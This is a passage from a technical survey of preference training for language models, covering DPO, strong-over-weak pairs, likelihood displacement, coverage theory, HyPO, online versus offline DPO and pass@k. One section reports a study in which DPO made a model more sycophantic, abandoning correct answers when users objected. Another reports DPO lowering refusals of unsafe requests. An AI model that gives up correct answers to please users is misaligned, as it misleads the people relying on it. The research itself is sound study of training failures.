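| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 3 | 6.1 |

Supervised training moved the model towards the examples. DPO moved it in the direction from the rejected response to the chosen one, and went far past both until nearly every word it wrote was a heading. This supports the hypothesis and also shows that a preference pair gives a direction but does not specify how far to move the model.

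The same pattern appeared, much more weakly, on general quality. Geng and colleagues took UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset, and removed every response generated by a model about as good as Llama 3.2 3B or better. Supervised training on the remaining chosen responses cut the average benchmark score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 64.5. A proof for logistic regression, a simplified case, suggests this happens because the difference between two weak teachers can point in the right direction even when both are misleading.

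Geng and colleagues then rebuilt Tülu 3's preference data without any strong model. Qwen 2.5 3B wrote the chosen responses and Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote the rejected ones, with no judge to check which was better. Tülu 3's supervised 8-billion-parameter model performed as well across 11 benchmarks when trained on these pairs as it did with the official recipe. Generating the data took about 6% of the original computation and avoided the $10,000 cost of GPT-4o. The chosen responses had to be at least roughly as good as those of the model being trained. Above that level, the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses mattered most.

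*Olmo 3* compares two ways of using preference pairs to train a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model that had already had supervised training. In each pair, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen response and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one. The model started with an average score of 70.3 on ten benchmarks. Further supervised training on the chosen responses lowered the average to 64.5, with drops on all ten benchmarks, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9.

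Qwen3 32B averages 83.2, so the model was not learning from a weaker teacher. The developers think that Qwen3 32B's responses were worse than the data their model had already trained on, so imitating them could not help. DPO raised the score on AIME 2025 from 58.8 to 66.3 but lowered the score for following precise instructions from 79.7 to 75.2. A developer whose supervised training has stopped helping should try pairing existing responses with worse ones before paying for better ones.

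### How neutral pairs made a model more sycophantic

If one model writes all the chosen responses and another writes all the rejected ones, DPO rewards whatever distinguishes the first model from the second, including traits nobody meant to teach. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports one such trait, sycophantic agreement, in the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Olmo 3.

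The sycophantic agreement rate measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects. Each model answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions that all the models in the study got right at first. The user then replied with one of 11 challenges, such as asking whether the model was sure or telling it that it was wrong. The rate is the share of answers that changed from correct to incorrect, averaged over the challenges.

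The rate was 12% after supervised training and 32% after DPO, and it stayed about the same through reinforcement learning. The DPO data consisted of 125,000 strong-over-weak pairs, 125,000 judged pairs and 10,000 longer conversations. To find the cause, Blank and colleagues repeated the DPO stage on parts of this data. Training on the strong-over-weak pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, while training on the judged pairs alone raised the rate less than half as much as the full dataset did.

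In the strong-over-weak pairs, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen responses and was 22.5 times as sycophantic as Qwen3 0.6B, which wrote the rejected ones. Swapping the chosen and rejected labels lowered the student's sycophancy rate to 0.6%, well below where it had started. Across 15 further DPO runs with other pairs of teachers, the logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the student's rate.

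The judged pairs probably did less harm because they came from a pool of 23 models, so no single model's habits distinguished the chosen responses. Tülu 3 shows the same pattern. Its official preference data, all of it judged, slightly lowered the rate, but DPO more than doubled the rate when Blank and colleagues regenerated the responses with the two Qwen models.

Reading the data would not have revealed the problem. Only 4% of the examples had more than one user turn, and only 11 contained a factual correction by the user, none of which showed the model giving in. A language model that graded the pairs found agreement with the user's stance in 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones. Blank and colleagues also removed the 60,000 examples that an attribution method linked most closely to the behaviour, but the rate did not fall. About 75,000 pairs were enough to produce the full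 effect, so a developer would have to discard most of the dataset to avoid it.

Changing the loss did not help, since KTO, IPO, ORPO, SimPO and two versions of APO all gave rates at least as high as DPO's. Supervised training on the chosen responses raised the rate less than half as much as DPO did. The experiments covered only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and one kind of factual question, so the size of the effect elsewhere is uncertain. Even so, the results with reversed labels are strong evidence that the choice of teachers caused it. A developer who uses strong-over-weak pairs should test both teachers for unwanted traits before generating the data, and either pick teachers with similar rates or mix in responses from many models, rated by a judge.

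### When the chosen response becomes less likely

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term likelihood displacement for cases where DPO reduces its loss but makes the chosen response less likely. This is harmless if the probability moves to equally good responses, but in the paper's experiments it sometimes moved to responses with the opposite meaning.

The cause is similarity between the two responses. A language model computes a vector for the text so far, and a token's score is the inner product of that vector with the token's own vector. One DPO step on a pair of single-token answers moves the text's vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose the chosen answer "No" has the vector (1, 0), the rejected answer "Never" has (1, 1), and "Yes" has (−1, −0.5). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (0, −1).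 Moving that way leaves the score of "No" unchanged, lowers that of "Never" and raises that of "Yes":

| Answer | Change in score per unit step | Probability before | Probability after 4 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | 0 | 85% | 53% |
| Never (rejected) | −1 | 5% | 0.1% |
| Yes | +0.5 | 10% | 46% |

"No" is now over 900 times as likely as "Never", up from 17 times, so the loss has improved. The negative meaning that the two words share cancelled out of the update. Razin and colleagues saw this in real models. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" on a single prompt, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most.

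One experiment used DPO to try to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse more unsafe requests. The model wrote two responses to each request, and a judge marked refusals as better. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so most pairs contained two similar texts. After training, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and with Gemma-2B-IT it fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Each model's pairs came from its own samples, so matching the data to the policy does not prevent the problem.

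Displacement is common. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven earlier papers on DPO's tendency to push the probabilities of both responses towards zero. In a model with 410 million parameters, *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) found that the lost probability went to outputs the model was already confident in. Still, DPO usually improves general chat models, so Razin and colleagues expect displacement to be harmless in many of them.

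The simplest way to detect it is to record the average log-probability of the chosen responses during training, alongside the loss. If it falls, the developer should sample from the policy to see what has replaced them. Razin and colleagues also devised a score that predicts which pairs will cause trouble before training begins. Let H₊ be the sum of the model's hidden vectors over the tokens of the chosen response, and H₋ the same sum for the rejected one. The score, called CHES, is

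$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H_+,H_-\rangle-\lVert H_+\rVert^2$$

A higher score means the model represents the two responses more similarly. Computing it takes one forward pass over the dataset. Razin and colleagues trained three models on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, grouped by score. The log-probability of the chosen responses always fell further when the models were trained on higher-scoring groups, and it rose when they were trained on the lowest-scoring ones. The edit distance between the two responses did not predict displacement. The raw score depends on response length, so they used a length-normalised version to filter data.

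Several remedies have some evidence behind them:

- **Filtering.** Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest scores, and DPO no longer reduced refusals. Keeping up to 15% worked similarly, but beyond that the refusal rate dropped again. Few developers can afford to discard 85% of their pairs, though most datasets will have fewer near-duplicates than this one.
- **A supervised term.** Adding the ordinary supervised loss on the chosen response also stopped the fall in refusals, but filtering raised the refusal rate more. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) used such a term with length-normalised DPO and saw little decline in the chosen responses' likelihood, although it did not test the same setup without the term. ORPO has a supervised term built in.
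- **Using similar pairs differently.** *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) trains on the chosen responses of hard-to-separate pairs with the supervised loss, and keeps DPO for the clearer pairs. In its tests, this did better than adding a supervised term to DPO for every pair.

Pairs with a large difference in quality should be less at risk, but CHES measures similarity between the model's hidden vectors, and these can still be similar for a good and a bad response. A developer who builds strong-over-weak pairs should record the log-probabilities of the chosen responses too.

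### Preparing prompts for on-policy training

On-policy training needs no stored responses, so the main task in preparing data is choosing prompts. GRPO learns nothing from the scores when they are all the same within a group. If the policy solves a problem with probability *p*, the chance of this in a group of 8 is p⁸ + (1−p)⁸:

| Success rate | Groups of 8 with identical scores |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% |
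| 62.5% | 2.4% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 95% or 5% | 66% |

Olmo 3's developers filtered prompts before training their 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. The starting model generated eight responses to each prompt, with the same sampling settings as in training, and the developers dropped every prompt for which more than five responses (62.5%) were correct. This removed easy prompts but kept those the model never solved, which might become solvable as it improved. However, the developers halved the number of prompts from several kinds of mathematics problem that were especially hard for the model.

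Eight responses give only a rough estimate of difficulty. A prompt with a true success rate of 50% has a 14% chance of getting at least six correct responses and being discarded, while a prompt with a true rate of 80% has a 20% chance of passing the filter. More responses would make the estimate more accurate, but generating eight already takes a lot of compute. At 10,000 tokens per response, testing 100,000 prompts eight times takes 8 billion tokens.

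For the 32-billion-parameter model, the developers reused the prompts filtered for the smaller model instead of repeating the test. They relied on active sampling, which keeps generating responses to new prompts until the batch contains enough groups with mixed scores. Active sampling adapts as the policy improves, whereas a filter applied once gradually goes out of date. Some reuse seems safe, since the supervised 7-billion-parameter model learned about equally well from prompts filtered by its own success rate and from prompts filtered by the DPO model's. For the chat models, the developers skipped difficulty filtering and chose easier mathematics and coding datasets instead.

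Chat questions with a reference answer had no pass rate, so the developers had another model answer each prompt eight times and scored the word overlap between its answers and the reference from 0 to 1. They removed prompts with an average score below 0.1 or above 0.8. A very low overlap can mean that the question is too hard or that the reference answer is wrong, and either makes the prompt a poor source of reward.

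The final set for the reasoning models had about 105,000 prompts, with 30,186 each for mathematics and instruction following, 23,110 for coding and 21,387 for general chat. Training on instruction following alone raised scores on that task but lowered the quality of chat responses, while the mixture kept both high. The developers also removed any prompt that contained at least half of the eight-word sequences in a test question. Preference pairs need the same check, because a benchmark question among the prompts would inflate the scores of any of these methods.

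## Why fixed data can fall short

Training on fixed preference pairs determines how the policy ranks the responses in the data, but not how much probability it gives to all the others. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The data compare only A and B, and A wins 90% of the time. With β at 1, two very different policies fit this data equally well:

| | A | B | C | DPO loss on a pair that A wins | KL from the reference model |
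|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Policy that stays close | 0.891 | 0.099 | 0.01 | 0.105 | 0.36 |
| Policy that drifts | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.105 | 3.86 |

Both policies make A nine times as likely as B, and the DPO loss depends on the policy only through that ratio, so the loss is the same for both. But the drifting policy answers with C nine times out of ten, and nobody has judged C, so it could be an excellent answer or gibberish.

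A KL penalty measured on the policy's own samples would reveal the drift. Nine in ten of those samples would be C, which is 90 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model. The average penalty would be 3.86 units of reward, compared with 0.36 for the policy that stays close to the reference model. An estimate from the stored responses would miss the drift because they include only A and B, which are both less likely under the policy than under the reference model.

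The DPO loss allows this drift but does not by itself cause it. How C's probability changes depends on how the network generalises from its updates on A and B. The drift occurred in Razin and colleagues' experiment with "No" and "Never", where an answer outside the pair gained most of the probability.

### Global and partial coverage

Coverage is how well the responses in the training data represent those that a good policy would give. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, proved that offline contrastive methods need much stronger coverage than on-policy reinforcement learning does. They assume that the reference model wrote the responses in the data, and they measure coverage by the smallest number *K* that satisfies

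$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le K$$

for every prompt *x* and response *y*. Global coverage requires this for every possible policy π. One possible policy always gives the response that the reference model finds least likely, so the reference model has to give every response a probability of at least 1/*K*. In the example, *K* is 100, because C has a probability of 0.01.

For a real language model, *K* is enormous. A vocabulary of 128,256 tokens allows more than 10^510 different responses of 100 tokens, so at least one of them must have a probability below 10^−510. DPO's shortfall from the best achievable objective is guaranteed to be at most proportional to *K*√ε, where ε is the average squared error of its implied rewards on the reference model's responses. When *K* is 10^510, this bound is too large to guarantee anything.

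Song and colleagues also show that DPO has no guarantee without global coverage, even if its implied rewards are almost exactly right on the data. Suppose the reference model never produces response C, and the implied rewards of responses A and B are both 0.01 too low. The difference between them is still correct. But with β at 0.1, the probabilities of A and B each shrink by a factor of e^−0.1, or about 0.905, and the missing 9.5% goes to C. The KL divergence is then infinite because C has zero probability under the reference model. A real language model gives every response some probability, so the divergence would be finite but could be very large.

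Partial coverage requires the inequality to hold only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. This is enough for on-policy reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, because the penalty keeps the policy within that range. The penalty is zero for the reference model, so the optimal policy's penalty cannot exceed its gain in reward over the reference model. If all scores lie between −R and R, that gain is at most 2R, so the divergence is at most 2R/β.

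The proof depends on the limit on scores. If a reward model could give C an arbitrarily high score, the policy trained on it would drift too. Suppose a developer limits scores to between −2 and 2 in the three-response example. To fit the data, A has to score about 2.2 more than B. Drift is greatest when B scores −2, A about 0.2 and C the maximum of 2, and the optimal policy then gives C about 10% of the time. The drifting policy in the table would need C to score 6.2 more than A, which the limit rules out. DPO has no such limit, because its implied reward is the logarithm of a probability ratio and can take any value.

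The theorem compares worst-case guarantees, so we can't infer from it how large the difference will be in practice. Even under partial coverage, *K* can grow exponentially with the allowed divergence. The negative result covers DPO and IPO, and Song and colleagues only conjecture that it extends to other offline losses. Moving probability to unseen responses can also be useful. In one of their examples, the best response is missing from the data but shares features with responses that are included. DPO can then correctly make it more likely while making both responses in the preference pair less likely.

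### HyPO

Song and colleagues used their analysis to design hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), which adds the missing KL penalty to DPO. At each step, HyPO computes the DPO loss on a batch of stored pairs. It also has the policy generate new responses to some prompts, and uses them to estimate the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. It then updates the policy on the DPO loss plus λ times this estimate. Nobody has to judge the new responses, so HyPO needs no reward model or critic. However, it has to generate text during training, and the reference model has to stay loaded because its probabilities for new responses can't be cached in advance.

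They compared HyPO with DPO on summarising Reddit posts, using LoRA adapters and GPT-4 as the judge:

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

At both sizes, models trained with HyPO drifted less and wrote better summaries than those trained with DPO, but their win rate was still below published results for PPO. In a general chat experiment, the last four layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model were trained with each method. DPO lowered the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. Uncontrolled drift therefore seems to explain some, but not all, of DPO's disadvantage.

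### How coverage improves from round to round

Song and colleagues treat coverage as fixed, but in on-policy training it changes as the policy generating the data changes. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) analysed this change in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. They studied online DPO in rounds, in which the policy trains on one batch of newly labelled pairs before generating responses for the next.

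Their main results are for a simplified kind of policy:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)}$$

π₀ is the starting policy, φ(x,y) is a fixed list of numbers describing the response, and training adjusts only the weights θ. The target weights θ* give the optimal policy for the KL-regularised objective. Let *r* be the distance between the current weights and θ*, and let *K*(*r*) measure how poorly a policy at that distance can cover the target policy's responses. *K*(*r*) equals 1 at the target and is at most e^{2r}. Ignoring constants, training on *n* pairs from a policy at distance *r* reduces the distance to about √(*K*(*r*)/*n*).

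Suppose the starting policy is at a distance of 5, *K*(*r*) is as bad as e^{2r}, and each round uses 22,000 pairs:

| Round | Distance at the start | *K* | Distance at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 22,026 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 7.4 | 0.018 |
| 3 | 0.018 | 1.04 | 0.007 |

The first round makes slow progress for its size because the starting policy rarely produces the responses that matter. But it brings the policy close enough to the target that the next batch contains many more of them. An offline learner trained on 66,000 pairs, all from the starting policy, would only reach a distance of about 0.58, because *K* stays at 22,026 for every pair.

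To bring the distance down to ε from a starting distance of *R*, the two approaches need roughly these numbers of labelled pairs:

$$n_{\text{offline}}\gtrsim\frac{K(R)}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad n_{\text{on-policy}}\approx\max\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\;K(R)\,\ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

The offline formula multiplies the coverage constant by 1/ε², whereas the on-policy formula multiplies it only by a logarithm and has 1/ε² in a separate term. With the numbers from the example, reaching a distance of 0.1 takes about 2.2 million pairs offline and 86,000 on-policy. Reaching 0.01 takes about 220 million offline and 250,000 on-policy.

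These results depend on several assumptions:

- The policy has the simplified form above, and the optimal policy is one of those it can represent.
- Labels follow the true preference probabilities, which fit the Bradley-Terry model.
- Each batch contains at least about *K*(*R*) pairs. With smaller batches, the first round may not bring the policy any closer to the target.
- Rewards are bounded relative to β, and the optimal policy's responses vary in every feature.

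The constants left out of the example also grow with the number of features, so a developer can use the formulas to compare how the two approaches scale, but not to work out how many pairs to buy.

The assumption about labels matters most for the choice between PPO and DPO. The offline bound applies to anything a developer can compute from response pairs generated by the starting policy, including a reward model trained on those pairs and a PPO policy trained against that reward model. The theorem therefore shows the value of collecting new judgements on new responses, but it gives no reason to expect PPO to beat DPO when all the human comparisons were collected before training.

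Kim and colleagues also removed the dependence on coverage in the simplified setting. They drew half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution of responses, chosen in advance to vary as informatively as possible. Two rounds are then enough. Fixed data can therefore be informative, but choosing it this way requires knowing the relevant features.

In their experiments, a separate reward model labelled the responses. On the summarisation task, a Pythia model with about 1 billion parameters improved steadily over five rounds of on-policy DPO. DPO on the first round's pairs alone stopped improving early and sometimes got worse after the first pass. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, they measured the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for response length. The starting model won 32.0%. Three passes of offline DPO raised this to 41.3%,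 while on-policy DPO reached 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% after one, two and three rounds. Each new round also added labels, so the on-policy runs had more labelled data as well as fresher data, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

### The puzzle of the reward model

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, asked why on-policy training helps even when it uses no new human judgements. In the usual pipeline, a reward model learns from fixed preference pairs. Training it can lose information about human preferences but can't add any, and sampling from the policy adds none either. By this argument, DPO, which learns from the pairs directly, should do at least as well as on-policy training.

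Under ideal conditions, DPO and reinforcement learning with a learned reward model provably have the same solutions. The main condition is that the reward model can represent exactly the reward functions that the policy can imply through DPO. Both methods then fit the same set of reward functions to the recorded choices, so they have the same best fit. The proof also assumes that training finds the exact optimum and, when there is a reference model, that the policy network can represent the optimal policy.

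This equivalence holds whatever the coverage of the data, but it concerns the whole set of best-fitting solutions. In the example with three responses, a reward model with no limit on its scores can give C any score without fitting the data less well, so using a reward model can also lead to the drifting policy. This is consistent with Song and colleagues' result, because the advantage they proved comes from limiting the scores, which breaks the condition that both routes can represent the same functions.

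### Summaries written with the same loss

Swamy and colleagues then tested for this difference in practice, under conditions close to the theorem's. They used the Reddit summarisation task and trained every policy with the DPO loss and the same hyperparameters. The reward model started from the same supervised checkpoint as the policy, learned from the same human comparisons and had just one extra layer. The online arm used online DPO, with 25 summaries to choose from for each prompt.

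The version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference gives the win rates against human-written summaries, with GPT-4o as the judge and results averaged over three runs:

| Training | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | – |
| Online DPO from the supervised model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
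| Online DPO from the offline DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Online DPO starting from the supervised model had a win rate about 6 points higher than offline DPO at both model sizes, with the same number of gradient steps. Running online DPO after offline DPO also helped, even though the reward model was trained on the same comparisons as the offline policy. The offline baseline was strong because the experimenters had spent a long time tuning it.

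Each "online" run was only one round of training on samples from the policy it started with, so the policy did not generate new responses after every update. The gain came from replacing the original pairs with the policy's own summaries, ranked by the reward model.

Swamy and colleagues considered several explanations before proposing their own:

| Possible explanation | Evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
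| Offline DPO fails to stay close to the reference model | Both arms used the same regularisation | The gap remained |
| Extra samples make the policy easier to optimise | They nearly tripled the number of prompts for online DPO | Win rates barely changed |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | They rebuilt the pairs using only the supervised model's summaries | Online DPO still improved the offline DPO model |
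| Reward models judge unfamiliar responses better | They used each kind of model to pick the best of up to 25 new summaries | True, but it leaves the cause open |

They also doubted that on-policy samples are valuable in themselves, because a model trained on the old data labels those samples. In principle, one could compute the best policy for a reward model without sampling from the policy.

The experiment with the supervised model's own summaries also gives some evidence that the source of the responses matters. GPT-4o labelled those summaries, and offline DPO on them did about as well as online DPO from the supervised model. The original human comparisons covered summaries from many policies, and this mismatch with the starting model may explain part of the 6-point gap. A developer can remove the mismatch before training by sampling from the starting model. Only the second round, sampled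 from the model after DPO had changed it, still gave an advantage.

### Judging as the easier task

Swamy and colleagues favour an explanation based on a generation-verification gap, meaning that for many tasks recognising a good response is simpler than producing one. In their example of a maze, a model can judge a path by learning only that it should reach the exit without crossing a wall, but to produce a path it has to learn which way to turn in every cell. A limited set of comparisons may be enough to learn the rule for judging but not all the turns.

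A reward model trained on such a task tends to find a simple rule that fits the comparisons. On-policy training then searches for a policy that is optimal under that rule. DPO searches among all policies, including many that fit the comparisons but are not optimal under any simple rule, so it needs more data to find a good one.

The equivalence theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns the best fit, not how much data a network needs to find a good one. DPO's implied reward is also more complicated than an ordinary reward, because a reward model gives one score to a finished response, whereas a policy's probability for each token has to reflect how well all possible continuations would turn out. When Swamy and colleagues trained both kinds of model on the same comparisons, the ordinary reward model was more accurate on held-out pairs, even when they removed the reference model from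 the DPO loss. A reward model with 1.4 billion parameters was also about as good as one with 6.9 billion at choosing the best summary from a 6.9-billion-parameter policy, which suggests that judging these summaries doesn't take a large network.

If this explanation is right, online DPO should have no advantage when judging is as hard as generating. They tested two such cases, each time running online DPO from the offline DPO model:

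- **Two-word summaries.** With so few tokens to choose, writing a summary should be hardly more complex than judging one. GPT-4o wrote and ranked the training pairs. Offline DPO won 21.9% of comparisons and online DPO 23.2%.
- **Overlap with a hidden summary.** The score was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a human-written summary appear in the response in the same order. The reward model could not see the human summary, so to judge well it would have had to know what that summary contained, and a model with that knowledge could simply write it. Offline DPO scored 0.354 and online DPO 0.352. A second pass of offline DPO scored 0.358, so there was still room for improvement.

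The gap nearly vanished in the first case and vanished in the second, as predicted. Both results have other possible explanations, though. There are far fewer two-word summaries than full ones, so a fixed dataset covers them much better, and the coverage theorems would also predict a smaller gap. With the hidden summaries, the reward model may have been inaccurate, and any theory would predict little benefit from training on inaccurate scores.

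A third prediction is that the gap should disappear with unlimited data, because enough comparisons would teach the policy the right choice at every step. Swamy and colleagues trained on different fractions of the dataset, and the gap stayed roughly constant even when they used all of it. They take this to mean that the available data is far from enough. The result is consistent with their explanation but doesn't confirm the prediction.

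### Two earlier studies

Two 2024 studies had already investigated when and why on-policy training helps. Their models were small by current standards, but their controlled experiments can still be used to test the later theories.

Tang and colleagues compared online and offline IPO on four datasets, covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. They used an 11-billion-parameter preference model in place of human judges, and most of the policies had 770 million parameters. A policy can gain more reward by drifting further from the supervised model, so they compared the two methods at equal KL divergence from that model. Online IPO generally did better at the same divergence, and its best result was higher on all four datasets. With both methods, the policies eventually got worse as they drifted further, because each method was optimising an imperfect substitute for the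 true preferences.

Their most informative experiment tested whether online training does better because it covers a wider range of responses. They saved every labelled pair from an online run and trained a new policy offline on the same pairs. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run exactly, because the same data leads to the same updates. When they shuffled the pairs, most of the advantage disappeared and the policy did little better than one trained on the ordinary offline data, though a small amount of shuffling did no harm.

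On general chat, however, the shuffled data nearly matched online training. It also matched online training when IPO was replaced with supervised training on the better response in each pair. With larger policies, up to 11 billion parameters, the shuffled data closed much of the gap on two of the three tasks tested. Order may therefore matter less for large models than the main result suggests.

Higher-quality responses did not help much either. Tang and colleagues built an offline dataset of response pairs written entirely by the final online policy, which was much better than the supervised model. The supervised model barely improved when trained on this dataset. Pairs with at least one response from the supervised model worked better, apparently because they matched what the policy wrote at the start of training.

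They also found that offline policies recognised the preferred response in the original data more accurately than online policies did (60% to 70% of the time, against about 50% or less), yet the online policies wrote better responses. A falling DPO or IPO loss is therefore poor evidence that the policy's writing is improving.

To study where the best responses lie relative to the reference model, Tajwar and colleagues trained language models on artificial tasks in which the reward depended only on response length. In one task, the shortest possible response was best, and the reference model rarely produced responses that short. In another, the best response had the dataset's average length, about 203 tokens, which the reference model produced often. They varied how old the samples were by changing how many they generated between rounds of updates.

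With PPO, fresher samples led to shorter responses and faster learning on the first task but made almost no difference on the second. The advantage was largest when the preference data was also skewed so that most of it differed from the reference model's responses. Fresher samples also helped with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark that simulates human preferences. Using each sample for several updates did less harm than training on old samples, at least with PPO, which did about as well with eight updates per sample as with one. Sampling from the reference model is also limited if that model almost never gives a good response.

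### Where the explanations conflict

The sharpest conflict is between Tang and colleagues' experiments and Kim and colleagues' analysis of a simplified setting. In that setting, the order of the data cannot matter, because each training round finds the single best fit to its batch. In the experiments, however, shuffling the data removed most of the benefit. The analysis also implies that responses from a policy near the target should be the most informative, but responses from the best policy were among the least useful in the experiments.

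The difference probably comes from how real networks learn. A network takes many small steps from its starting point, and training it on responses it would hardly ever generate may do little to change the ones it does generate. A policy trained on shuffled data also makes different mistakes from the policy that generated the data, and nothing corrects those mistakes because they never appear in the training set. This agrees with Song and colleagues' result, because a dataset can contain many good responses and still let the policy drift towards others.

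The shuffled data also counts against the idea that easier judging explains everything. The same preference model labelled the data in both the shuffled and online runs, so the offline policy had the benefit of that model's judgement but still did worse. Easier judging can explain why a reward model's labels are good enough to improve a policy that learned from the same comparisons, but not why the labels need to be on responses the policy is currently writing.

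The explanations are otherwise compatible for the usual pipeline. Fixed preference pairs do not determine the policy's behaviour on other responses. A reward model provides some of the missing information, often more accurately than the policy would, and scoring fresh samples with it addresses the policy's current mistakes. Tajwar and colleagues also found that this matters less when the reference model often gives good responses, because a fixed dataset will then contain them.

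The benefit of on-policy data also varies between models. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* reports that, for DPO, on-policy data was three times as effective as fixed data with Llama 3 but 0.4 times as effective with Zephyr. It proposes that alignment has two stages, and that varied data helps more in the first and high-quality data helps more in the second. A model in the first stage may gain more from other models' responses than from its own, so a developer should compare the two sources on a small sample before generating on-policy data at scale.

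## How far sampling from the model explores

Fresh samples show the mistakes a policy is making, but they rarely include responses the policy is very unlikely to give. Researchers use "exploration" for several ways of finding such responses. PPO, GRPO and online DPO rely on random sampling from the policy, while methods with an exploration bonus search for responses that are rare or of uncertain value. Training on another model's responses can also expose a policy to behaviour it would not yet reliably produce, as Zhao and colleagues note.

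### When every answer in a group is wrong

If the policy solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of 8 answers contains no correct one with probability 0.99⁸, or 92%. GRPO then learns nothing from the scores. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that the problems at the limit of a model's ability therefore contribute least to its training. The chance of a group with no success depends on the group size:

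| Success rate | Group of 8 | Group of 16 | Group of 64 | Group of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66% | 44% | 4% | Under 0.1% |
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 53% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 98% | 94% | 77% |

Larger groups make a given problem more likely to contribute to training, but they don't reduce the average number of attempts per correct answer. At a 1% success rate, that average is 100 whatever the group size. One group of 64 responses has a 47% chance of containing a correct answer. Eight groups of 8, each on a different problem of the same difficulty, use the same number of responses and produce an average of 0.62 groups with a correct answer. A developer with plenty of hard problems therefore gains little from larger groups.

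Active sampling replaces groups whose responses all get the same score, but at a 1% success rate it takes about 13 groups of eight, or 104 responses, to get one with mixed scores. *DAPO* used an earlier version that sampled three times as many prompts as each batch needed. *Olmo 3* reports that continuous active sampling made training more stable and stopped batches from shrinking as more groups became uniform. However, active sampling fills batches mostly with problems of medium difficulty, because a problem with a 50% success rate gives mixed scores in 99% of groups and is therefore about 13 times as likely to enter the batch as one with a 1% rate.

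Filtering out easy prompts before training also reduces the amount of text to generate, but it doesn't make rare successes on hard prompts more common. The policy may still improve on hard prompts by learning from easier ones.

### Measuring what sampling can reach

The standard measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds, averaged over a set of problems. For a problem with success rate *p*, it equals 1 − (1−p)^k. The starting model's pass@8 is therefore the share of groups of 8 that contain a success. Evaluators usually draw *n* responses, count the *c* correct ones and estimate

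$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

With 2 correct answers out of 10, the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%.

Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@256 at the same time. Suppose a model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 2% of the time. Averaged over the two problems, its pass@1 is 6% and its pass@256 is almost 100%. If training changes the two rates to 90% and 0.1%, pass@1 rises to 45% but pass@256 falls to 61%. The trained model is much more useful to someone who asks once, but it now solves the second problem in only about one attempt in a thousand.

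### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning with a verifier in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the starting models caught up and overtook them when the number of attempts per problem, *k*, reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems at *k* = 128 than its trained version. In a separate run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

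Because a lucky guess also counts as a success, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school mathematics problems that each model could solve. The base model gave at least one valid solution to 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model to 23 of its 25. Six algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, produced similar results. By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 stayed well above its base model as *k* grew. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning made existing solutions more likely, whereas training on a teacher model's solutions could add new ones.

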